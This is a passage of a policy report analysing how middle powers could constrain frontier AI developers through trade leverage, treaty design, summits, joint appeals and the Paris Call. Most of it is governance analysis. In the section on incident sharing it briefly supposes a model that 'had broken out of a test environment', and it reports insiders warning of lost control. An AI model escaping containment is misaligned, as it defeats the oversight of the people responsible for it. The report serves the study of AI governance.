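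The two large states could make a deal without anyone else, since each would gain 8 and give up 7. Each would do better still if only its rival kept the deal. The smaller states can act as brokers and try to help the two reach and verify a deal, or they can impose a penalty of at least 3 on a large state that refuses. Shared equally, that is less than 0.4 per member, but the large state can direct all its retaliation at one member, and the others may not help that member.

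Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a world with two different kinds of countries and found that threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases the threat would have held a global agreement together, but it was not credible because carrying it out was not in members' interest. Payments between members sometimes made the threat credible. A middle-power coalition might also have to compensate whichever member lost most from a trade war.

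### What six treaties did to the states outside them

An entry-into-force clause determines whether the states that matter most have to be members before the duties begin.

| Treaty | Rule for entry into force | In force since | Conduct of states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world use of the listed chemicals | 1989 | Trade bans and aid helped bring in almost every state |
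| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | All 44 named states | Not in force | Most nuclear states stopped testing, some before the treaty |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 2005 | Little visible effect on American emissions |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 40 ratifications | 1999 | Less production and trade, but Russia went on using mines |
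| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of world emissions | 2016 | No penalty when the United States left |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition, 2017 | 50 ratifications | 2021 | No nuclear-armed state has disarmed |

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best case for penalties. From 1990 its members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members too. South Korea, which used these chemicals in the refrigerators and cars it exported, joined in 1992. China and India joined after members had set up a fund to help developing countries with the cost. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced one another, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as evidence that early members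 caused others to join. According to *The Paris Agreement* (Barrett 2016), the protocol also cut greenhouse gases by four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol attempted.

But the trade bans never had to move a superpower. The United States had pushed for the protocol and ratified it early, and the Soviet Union joined in 1988. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other advantages: people understood the risk of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, industry had reasonable substitutes, and most countries expected a net gain. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* notes some uncertainty about how much the protocol sped up the reductions. Nobody has a comparable substitute in AI, which would be a safe replacement for frontier models that companies could sell at a similar profit.

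A dispute over steel provides better evidence that outside pressure can move Washington. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recounts that the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after World Trade Organization (WTO) judges ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed to win in 2004. He lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But the EU had a market similar in size to America's and was enforcing rules that the United States had accepted. Since 2019, Washington has prevented the WTO's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of judges.

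Kyoto had no comparable penalty. American emissions in 2005 were 16% above their 1990 level, while the protocol would have required a 7% cut by 2008–2012. The penalty for members was also weak. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%, but it had to impose this penalty on itself. Canada missed its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011.

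Kyoto's clause also gave Russia a good deal of power as a holdout. After the United States rejected the protocol, the remaining industrial countries could not reach 55% of the group's emissions without Russia. In May 2004 Russia obtained European support for its entry into the WTO, and it ratified Kyoto that autumn. Its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so it didn't have to cut anything. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, calculated that under the clause, Kyoto could enter into force with limits on countries producing only 31% of world emissions, and that the limits would constrain countries producing 19%.

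The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the other parties had no way under the agreement to penalize it for leaving. Barrett told Inside Climate News (*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*) that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", which he thinks Paris doesn't provide.

The test-ban treaty has had more influence than its legal position suggests. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996, weeks before the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan, which have not signed, tested in 1998 and then declared moratoriums. Only North Korea is known to have tested since. But the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so the treaty can't have caused their restraint, though it may have helped preserve it. That restraint is easy to reverse.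 Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered new tests, although his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest case of a treaty made without the states it was meant to change. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks in 2017, and 122 governments adopted the text without them. More than 70 states have joined, none of them with nuclear weapons. In 2020 the United States wrote to members urging them to withdraw. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first meeting in 2022 but stayed away in 2025. Supporters hope to make nuclear weapons shameful over several decades, so it may be too early to call the treaty a failure, but the nuclear-armed states are still modernising their arsenals.

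### Canada's landmine ban and the states that left

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. The UN's disarmament conference worked by consensus and was making no progress on a ban. Axworthy's process was open to governments that already supported one, and delegates at the final negotiations in Oslo could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and a delay before some duties took effect. The others refused, and 122 states signed in December 1997 without the United States. Canada was leading a coalition rather than brokering between rivals.

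The United States did change its conduct somewhat. It had already stopped exporting these mines, it made very little use of them after 1991, and in 2014 President Obama ruled out using them outside Korea. Later presidents loosened this policy, restored it and loosened it again, and in November 2024 President Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. The ban probably made mines more embarrassing to use, but it did not stop the United States from supplying them once an ally seemed to need them. It restrained Russia even less, since Russian forces laid huge numbers of mines after invading Ukraine in 2022.

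Russia's neighbours joined the Mine Ban Treaty although Russia had not. Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia and Ukraine in 2005, and Finland and then Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). After the invasion of Ukraine, they began to reconsider. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania deposited their withdrawals at the UN on 27 June 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025), and these took effect six months later. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 (Ukrinform, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*, 2026), and Poland's in February.

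More countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The departing governments said Russia had become more dangerous, and *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (Reuters, 2025) reported that Lithuania and Finland were preparing to produce mines. Human Rights Watch objected that the withdrawals put civilians at long-term risk. The treaty's president accepted an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates, but she could not penalize the countries that left.

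In Barrett's terms, these five states had much more to lose from restraint than before, while the neighbour they feared had never accepted any. Similarly, a member of an AI treaty among middle powers would have a strong reason to leave if it believed its rival was gaining a military advantage from unrestricted models, and most treaties allow members to leave after a few months' notice.

### Making safety tests a condition of sale

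In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed using trade to influence AI developers directly, in a Project Syndicate commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their markets only to AI companies that accepted testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. Together these economies produce between a quarter and a third of world output.

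This resembles a product standard more than a punishment. Barrett's 2002 paper uses the catalytic converter, which cleans car exhaust, to explain why standards spread. Carmakers wanted to sell in the leading markets, so they built cars to those markets' rules. Each country that adopted the standard gave its neighbours a reason to follow. WTO rules allow a country to impose a standard if it applies equally to domestic and foreign producers. A government can therefore keep out an untested model without announcing sanctions against the United States.

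Italy has shown that a regulator can make a frontier developer change its service. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data for training. When the authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's published models and run them elsewhere. OpenAI wanted paying customers in Europe, so it had a reason to cooperate that DeepSeek lacked.

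The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention binds only the states that join it. The Act also covers foreign providers when people in the EU use their systems' output. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the EU. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

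OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The signatures are weak evidence that the Act changed how companies build models, because several signatories had already published safety policies. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe instead of changing it, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

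How useful market access is as leverage depends on what governments ask for in return. Suppose a developer earns 15 billion dollars a year in the coalition's markets. It would probably accept an audit that costs 50 million and delays each release by a month. It would not abandon a new model that it expected to bring in hundreds of billions, and its home government might not let it. Conditions of sale also don't cover models that a company never sells in those markets. A developer could use its most capable system for its own research, or supply it only to its own country's army. The EU Act exempts military uses and most research done before a model reaches the market.

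Governments would also have to keep the promise when doing so harmed their own countries. In his 2002 paper, Barrett points out that severe trade restrictions also harm the importer, which makes the threat hard to believe. If the best medical or programming model failed its audit, Korean hospitals and Brazilian software firms would press their governments for an exception, particularly if competitors abroad were already using the model.

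### A coalition to deter superintelligence

A more drastic proposal would have middle powers try to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building artificial superintelligence. It borrows the inspection rules from MIRI's draft agreement but doesn't assume that the United States or China will join at the start. Its advocates argue that middle powers can't win the race or stop it alone, and that if they do nothing, they can only ally with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins.

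Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would list forbidden kinds of research and the response to each. As an outsider moved towards more dangerous work, all members would simultaneously escalate from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

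The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world output and world population. Nobody would have to confront a superpower before then, which is a sensible way to keep early members from bearing the whole burden. The EU and Britain together have about a fifth of world output but only about 6% of world population. Adding Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil brings the population share to about 12%. In practice, the coalition would need India or several other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria.

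The advocates chose 20% as enough to put real pressure on the superpowers yet possible to reach without them. Barrett and Dannenberg would instead set the threshold at the point where every remaining outsider does better by joining, which could be far from 20%. In the example with two large states, the penalty had to exceed 3. If a superpower's leaders thought restraint meant giving up permanent dominance, they might value that dominance at 70 instead of 7, and the penalty would have to be 66. The advocates accept something close to this, since they expect economic pressure to work only if the coalition forms early, before a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach.

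One hope is that a superpower would eventually join in order to turn the coalition against the other. That would give the coalition far more power, but the superpower would first have to stop its own programme, which its rival might not do. The threat of force is even less convincing. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and a member that bombed an American data centre would risk its own destruction to prevent a danger that many governments still doubt.

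In MIRI's own agreement, by contrast, the pressure would come from a coalition that begins with the two superpowers. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, diplomacy and sanctions against states that stayed outside. MIRI also argues that an agreement doesn't need every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers hold important parts of the chip supply chain, but American companies design most of the leading AI chips and own the largest cloud services.

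### Retaliation and dependence

The United States can respond quickly to foreign rules it dislikes. Canada had introduced a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop it. In August he threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American companies. A market-access rule for AI would be an obvious target for similar threats.

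Retaliation doesn't always succeed. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of 50% on many Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's supreme court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and in November Trump removed the extra tariff from coffee, beef and other foods. Brazil sends only about an eighth of its exports to the United States, while Canada sends about three-quarters, so a coalition that relied on Canada would be easier to break than one that relied on Brazil or the EU. An advocate of the superintelligence proposal concedes that its first version did not deal with pressure on individual members, and suggests heavy penalties for any that defect. Such penalties might also discourage nervous governments from joining.

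Middle powers also need the technology they would be threatening to exclude, and a threat to refuse a model means little if the developer wasn't going to supply it. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that when Anthropic released a Claude Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, the first list included no company or government outside the United States. Developers may restrict access because they fear misuse or copying, or are short of computing power, and all of these are reasons to serve Americans first.

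BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a private discussion in Ottawa in June 2026. One policy adviser said that if Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to back up the demand. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant said that worried staff at American AI companies wanted middle powers to act. But Carney, the politician best known for urging middle powers to work together, had reportedly agreed that same week that the United States could lead an AI coalition, so he may not want to exclude Washington.

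Some writers conclude that middle powers should aim lower. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends modest joint efforts to preserve choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, wants safety advocates to turn from global governance to middle powers' national interests. That could eventually give middle powers more leverage, but it would do little to restrain a superpower in the meantime.

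The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) argues that such projects once depended on the tolerance of the United States, a "permissive hegemon" that let its allies build institutions it disliked. Washington stayed out of the International Criminal Court but did little to deter others from joining, and it barely objected when other countries revived the Pacific trade agreement that Trump had left. But Trump's second administration has imposed sanctions on court officials and threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China. The article adds that China is no safer as a patron, because it restricted trade and tourism with South Korea over an American missile-defence system.

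The article describes a real change but understates earlier US hostility to the International Criminal Court. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use force to free Americans held by the court. In 2003 the Bush administration suspended military aid to about 35 countries that had not promised to refuse to hand Americans over to it. Most members accepted the loss of aid and stayed. The court still has about 120 members, not including the United States.

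## What have middle powers obtained from AI summits and joint appeals?

Apart from the EU with its AI Act, middle powers have rarely tried to compel frontier developers to do anything. Since 2023 they have mostly tried easier methods, such as inviting the superpowers and the companies to summits or publishing joint appeals. These have produced many signatures, but it is harder to find cases where a government or company then did something it would not have done anyway.

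| Summit | Host | United States | China | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military AI) | Netherlands | Joined | Joined | About 60 countries |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Signed | Did not sign | 27 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military AI) | South Korea | Joined | Did not join | About 60 countries |
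| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Refused | Signed | About 60 countries |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military AI) | Spain | Did not join | Did not join | 35 countries |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Signed | Signed | More than 80 countries |

The United States and China both signed texts at The Hague, Bletchley and New Delhi that required almost nothing of them. But vague wording didn't guarantee their support, since the United States refused to sign a vague text in Paris.

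### Bletchley, 2023

Britain invited China to the first summit despite objections from some politicians in the governing party. Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety* counts 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU. They agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop policies to address them. China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that AI should always remain under human control, Courthouse News reported. Leaders were still appealing for almost the same thing three years later, which suggests that agreeing to it requires little of a government.

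The summit's most practical result came from a smaller meeting on the second day, without China. Several Western and Asian governments and the leading companies agreed that government bodies should be able to test new models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed the new British AI safety institute anything close to such access. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The companies still decided which models the institutes could test, when, and with how much access.

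Britain also got governments to support a scientific report on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Like the seismologists' work on nuclear testing, the report let rivals discuss evidence without having to agree on policy.

### Seoul, 2024, and the companies' promises

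South Korea and Britain held the second AI summit in May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States, but not China, as a signatory of the ministers' statement. Ministers agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They did not say how much help would count as meaningful.

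They left that question to the developers. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris. The policy had to describe which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would prevent them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own limits. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, describes these limits as thresholds beyond which companies wouldn't release their models.

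In 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt them. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and several others published theirs in the weeks around the Paris deadline, most likely because of it. But some of the documents were thin. xAI released a draft that applied only to future models, and did not finish it until August.

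Publishing a policy also does not guarantee that a company will follow it. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published the safety information. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the governments that organised the summit had not appointed anyone to settle the dispute.

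At Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network whose members would share what they knew about models and monitor safety incidents, according to the UK government. France had no such institute, so it set one up early in 2025. Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA* reproduces the announcement, which cites the Seoul Declaration as a reason. The French institute coordinates the work of four existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, a computer science research institute, and is not a new legal body. This is a modest result, but it is one of the few cases where a government named the summit promise it was carrying out.

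### Paris, 2025, and New Delhi, 2026

The Paris summit should have been used to check whether companies had kept their Seoul promises. France, which co-chaired the meeting with India, instead focused it on investment and the benefits of AI, and Macron used it to announce 109 billion euros of investment. In Olson's opinion column *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls vague pledges a step backwards and argues that the summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements. France's choice also illustrates Tallberg's point about the chair's power over the agenda, since a new host could quietly drop the previous host's main project.

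About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement. The United States refused, although France had removed most of what might have offended Washington. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the summit series, refused for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance.

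The Paris summit produced some smaller projects. One was a French-led coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact, which had little to do with controlling frontier models. The Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced in *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025) that Norway had joined.

India brought both superpowers back a year later with a declaration that promised only voluntary cooperation. Some companies also agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, an American official, told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still signed the declaration, presumably because it did not regard it as governance.

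Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group that attended India's summit, complained in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that the programme touched on nearly every AI topic, which made it hard for supporters of any one rule to build a coalition. The group also thought India was too close to the companies whose investment it wanted. A host that hopes to attract data centres will be reluctant to upset the firms that build them, and France had the same conflict of interest when it hosted the Paris summit.

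### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, known as REAIM, on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Governments agreed a joint call to action at the first meeting, in The Hague (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, 2023). About 60 countries supported it, including the United States and China.

The hosts sought a more specific text at Seoul in September 2024. It stated, among other things, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States supported the text but China didn't. Two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the same principle. China therefore had no fundamental objection to it, though China may have disliked other parts of the text or preferred to make the concession directly to Washington. The Seoul meeting may have helped officials prepare the wording,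 but there is no public evidence that it changed Xi's mind.

In February 2026 Spain hosted the third meeting, in A Coruña. Its principles covered human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 governments present supported them, and neither superpower did. In a short briefing, the Royal Australian Air Force described both superpowers as less engaged at a recent military AI summit, while armed forces were adopting the technology quickly. It suggested that middle powers could work on norms and training without the superpowers.

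That would help allies that operate together, because they could agree on how to test a targeting system before using it jointly. A country that expects to fight a superpower will find such rules harder to keep, as did the countries that left the landmine treaty. The clearest result of the military summits so far is that the Netherlands and South Korea used the support they had gathered to put the subject before the UN General Assembly.

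### What the September appeal asks for

By September 2026, some governments wanted something firmer than another summit declaration. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had begun calling foreign colleagues after warnings from inside AI companies. He said that if the heads of three arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. A few days later, he and Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

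Its first demand is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators sufficient access to assess the risks. The signatories did not define "qualified" or "sufficient", the words a company would argue about. They also asked companies to make testing mandatory, but only a government can force an unwilling company to test, and none of the signatories promised to pass a law requiring it.

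The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories could do much of this without waiting for the United States or China. For example, Singapore could tell Kenya and Germany about a model that had broken out of a test environment. But the signatories set no start date and named no office to receive the reports.

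In their third demand, the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain capability levels. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The wording is weaker than that comparison implies. The IAEA's own staff inspect nuclear sites, while an institution could "enable" verification just by publishing methods or training national inspectors. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but the leaders did not commit to either feature.

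The new body's power to convene states would be its closest equivalent to the IAEA's power to report a country to the Security Council. Somebody would first have to decide which capabilities count and who measures them, which the appeal leaves open, as the Hindustan Times noted. If each developer measured its own models, the body would rely on measurements from the companies it was meant to examine.

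The leaders also asked for less than some executives did. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the appeal does not call for slower development, although Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had done so days earlier. Modest demands make it easier for governments to sign. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said supporters still had to find practical ways to involve more countries.

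### Who signed it, and who objected

The launch included 22 leaders from 20 countries, among them both Finland's president and its prime minister, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Foreign ministers represented Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The following day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Leaders can still add their names.

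The group included Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan as well as several rich American allies, so it was not only Western. But as Stanciuc points out, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join, and neither did the superpowers. That same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20. Several capable middle powers were evidently pursuing separate plans.

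UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal and repeated its request for a new institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, was much less impressed, arguing that governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could already use European AI law and existing laws against hacking. He thought the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

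Spielkamp is right that enforcing an existing law is faster than negotiating a treaty, and the EU could do its part alone. But most of the executives he has in mind live in the United States, so his plan also needs US cooperation. Prosecutions under European or American law also would not determine what Chinese developers may do.

### What companies promised in Paris

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed the September appeal. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council that month to bring Altman and Amodei before the fifteen members on 23 September, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. On 9 November Macron gathered about fifty politicians, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, for talks that ended with a new declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and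 Security.

Six governments signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already supported the September appeal, while fifteen other countries that had supported it were absent. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without signing. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists UN and OECD representatives at the meeting but nobody from the European Union, which has the only binding rules on frontier models that most of these governments could use.

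The French presidency said that seven companies attended, but more signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names ten signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The first five had also signed the Seoul commitments, and none of the other five is a leading developer of frontier models. Google and Meta, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did any Chinese company.

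The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists both the Seoul commitments and the September appeal among its foundations. Its first promise is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color, evaluators would look particularly at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at loss of control over AI systems. They would build on the work of the government institutes whose network began at Seoul. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

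The signatories promised to improve early warnings and notification of serious events, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will also study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation on such events. Governments plan to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders. That last promise could eventually matter most to companies, because it might expose them to lawsuits.

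Developers accepted the most specific duties. They agreed to publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, to help qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and to strengthen internal oversight. They also promised mechanisms to interrupt a model's operation. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes this as a commitment to shut systems down when something goes wrong. ABC Color reports only that the companies promised to have a way of stopping a model, which doesn't settle when someone must use it or whether a government can order its use.

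CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc's article notes that it contains no shared risk limits. If two independent evaluators found that a new model would substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon, they could publish a summary and warn the signatories under the Paris Call. The developer could still release the model, because the companies and governments have not agreed on a result that would prevent release. The Seoul commitments at least required each company to name such a limit, although the company could choose it.

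Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Her position may help explain why Japan attended without signing, because a common framework detailed enough to compare companies would also limit how differently governments could treat them.

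### Could anyone catch a signatory breaking its word?

None of these texts is a treaty, so at best they are quasi-binding, meaning that breaking a promise has consequences. The Seoul company commitments come closest to this. They set a deadline and required a public document, so outsiders could check which companies had complied. Their main weakness was the lack of an official reviewer, which left the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro unresolved.

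Lawmakers have since given part of the Seoul promise legal force. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Signatories to the EU's code of practice make a similar commitment. The companies' earlier policies probably made these rules easier to write, because legislators could require an existing practice. But the legal force came from California and the EU, which could fine the companies, rather than from the summit's hosts.

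The Paris Call could become quasi-binding if its signatories build the repository, because the repository would show which companies had signed but submitted nothing. Like the Financial Action Task Force's list, it would also need organisations to act on it. Insurers, hospitals or government departments might, for example, refuse to buy a model without an entry. No signatory has promised to adopt such a rule.

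The September appeal does not count as an international AI agreement, because its signatories mainly asked others to act. The New Delhi declaration and the military principles don't either, because there is no agreed process for reviewing governments that ignore them.

### Britain, the Nordic countries and Geneva

Norway has done the most to sustain the September appeal. On 12 November its digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement with Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six areas in which the two governments will "explore collaboration". In the most relevant area, Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway plan to share methods for testing models and knowledge of the models' risks. The ministers also want international AI rules that are easier to use together.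 The statement also covers defence, computing infrastructure and research.

This brings Norway closer to a government that has unusual experience of testing frontier models and had signed neither of that autumn's appeals. But the statement expressly creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and all cooperation depends on available resources. The ministers announced no budget or joint test. They have therefore agreed only to look for ways to work together, and the agreement's value will depend on whether the two institutes publish or test anything together.

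Norway will also chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. Micaelsen told a meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November that the safety of the most advanced models would be his country's top priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). His ministry says it will follow up the September appeal. Six of the group's eight countries were on the original list, but Sweden and Lithuania were not, so Norway could begin its follow-up with those two. The group could also set up a small version of the incident reporting that the appeal requested and find out what governments are willing to share.

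At the Copenhagen meeting, the ministers also warned that their region relied too heavily on a few providers of digital services. That dependence reduces their leverage over the companies whose models they want to test, although it gives them another reason to want the information.

The next summit in the main series will take place in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland was not among the original supporters of either appeal, so it is not tied to either text. It also helped to rescue the internet talks of 2003–05, though largely by postponing the hardest question. Global Partners Digital reports that people on the sidelines in New Delhi wanted progress on red lines for certain uses of AI, on transparency and on standard incident reports. Swiss officials could set a deadline, as the Seoul hosts did in 2024, by asking the Paris signatories to bring their first evaluations and incident reports to Geneva.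 They would also have to reserve time on the programme to discuss which signatories had not brought any.

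## What AI institutions have middle powers helped to build in the UN and the Council of Europe?

Promises made at a summit can lapse when the next host prefers another subject, so some middle powers have tried to establish more permanent AI rules and sources of expertise. Since 2022 they have helped to produce a treaty at the Council of Europe, and a scientific panel and a yearly conference at the UN.

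### A treaty for public bodies

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In 2022 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss official Thomas Schneider, began negotiating a treaty. According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, the other participants were the EU, eleven non-member states (including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia), and 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations. China did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

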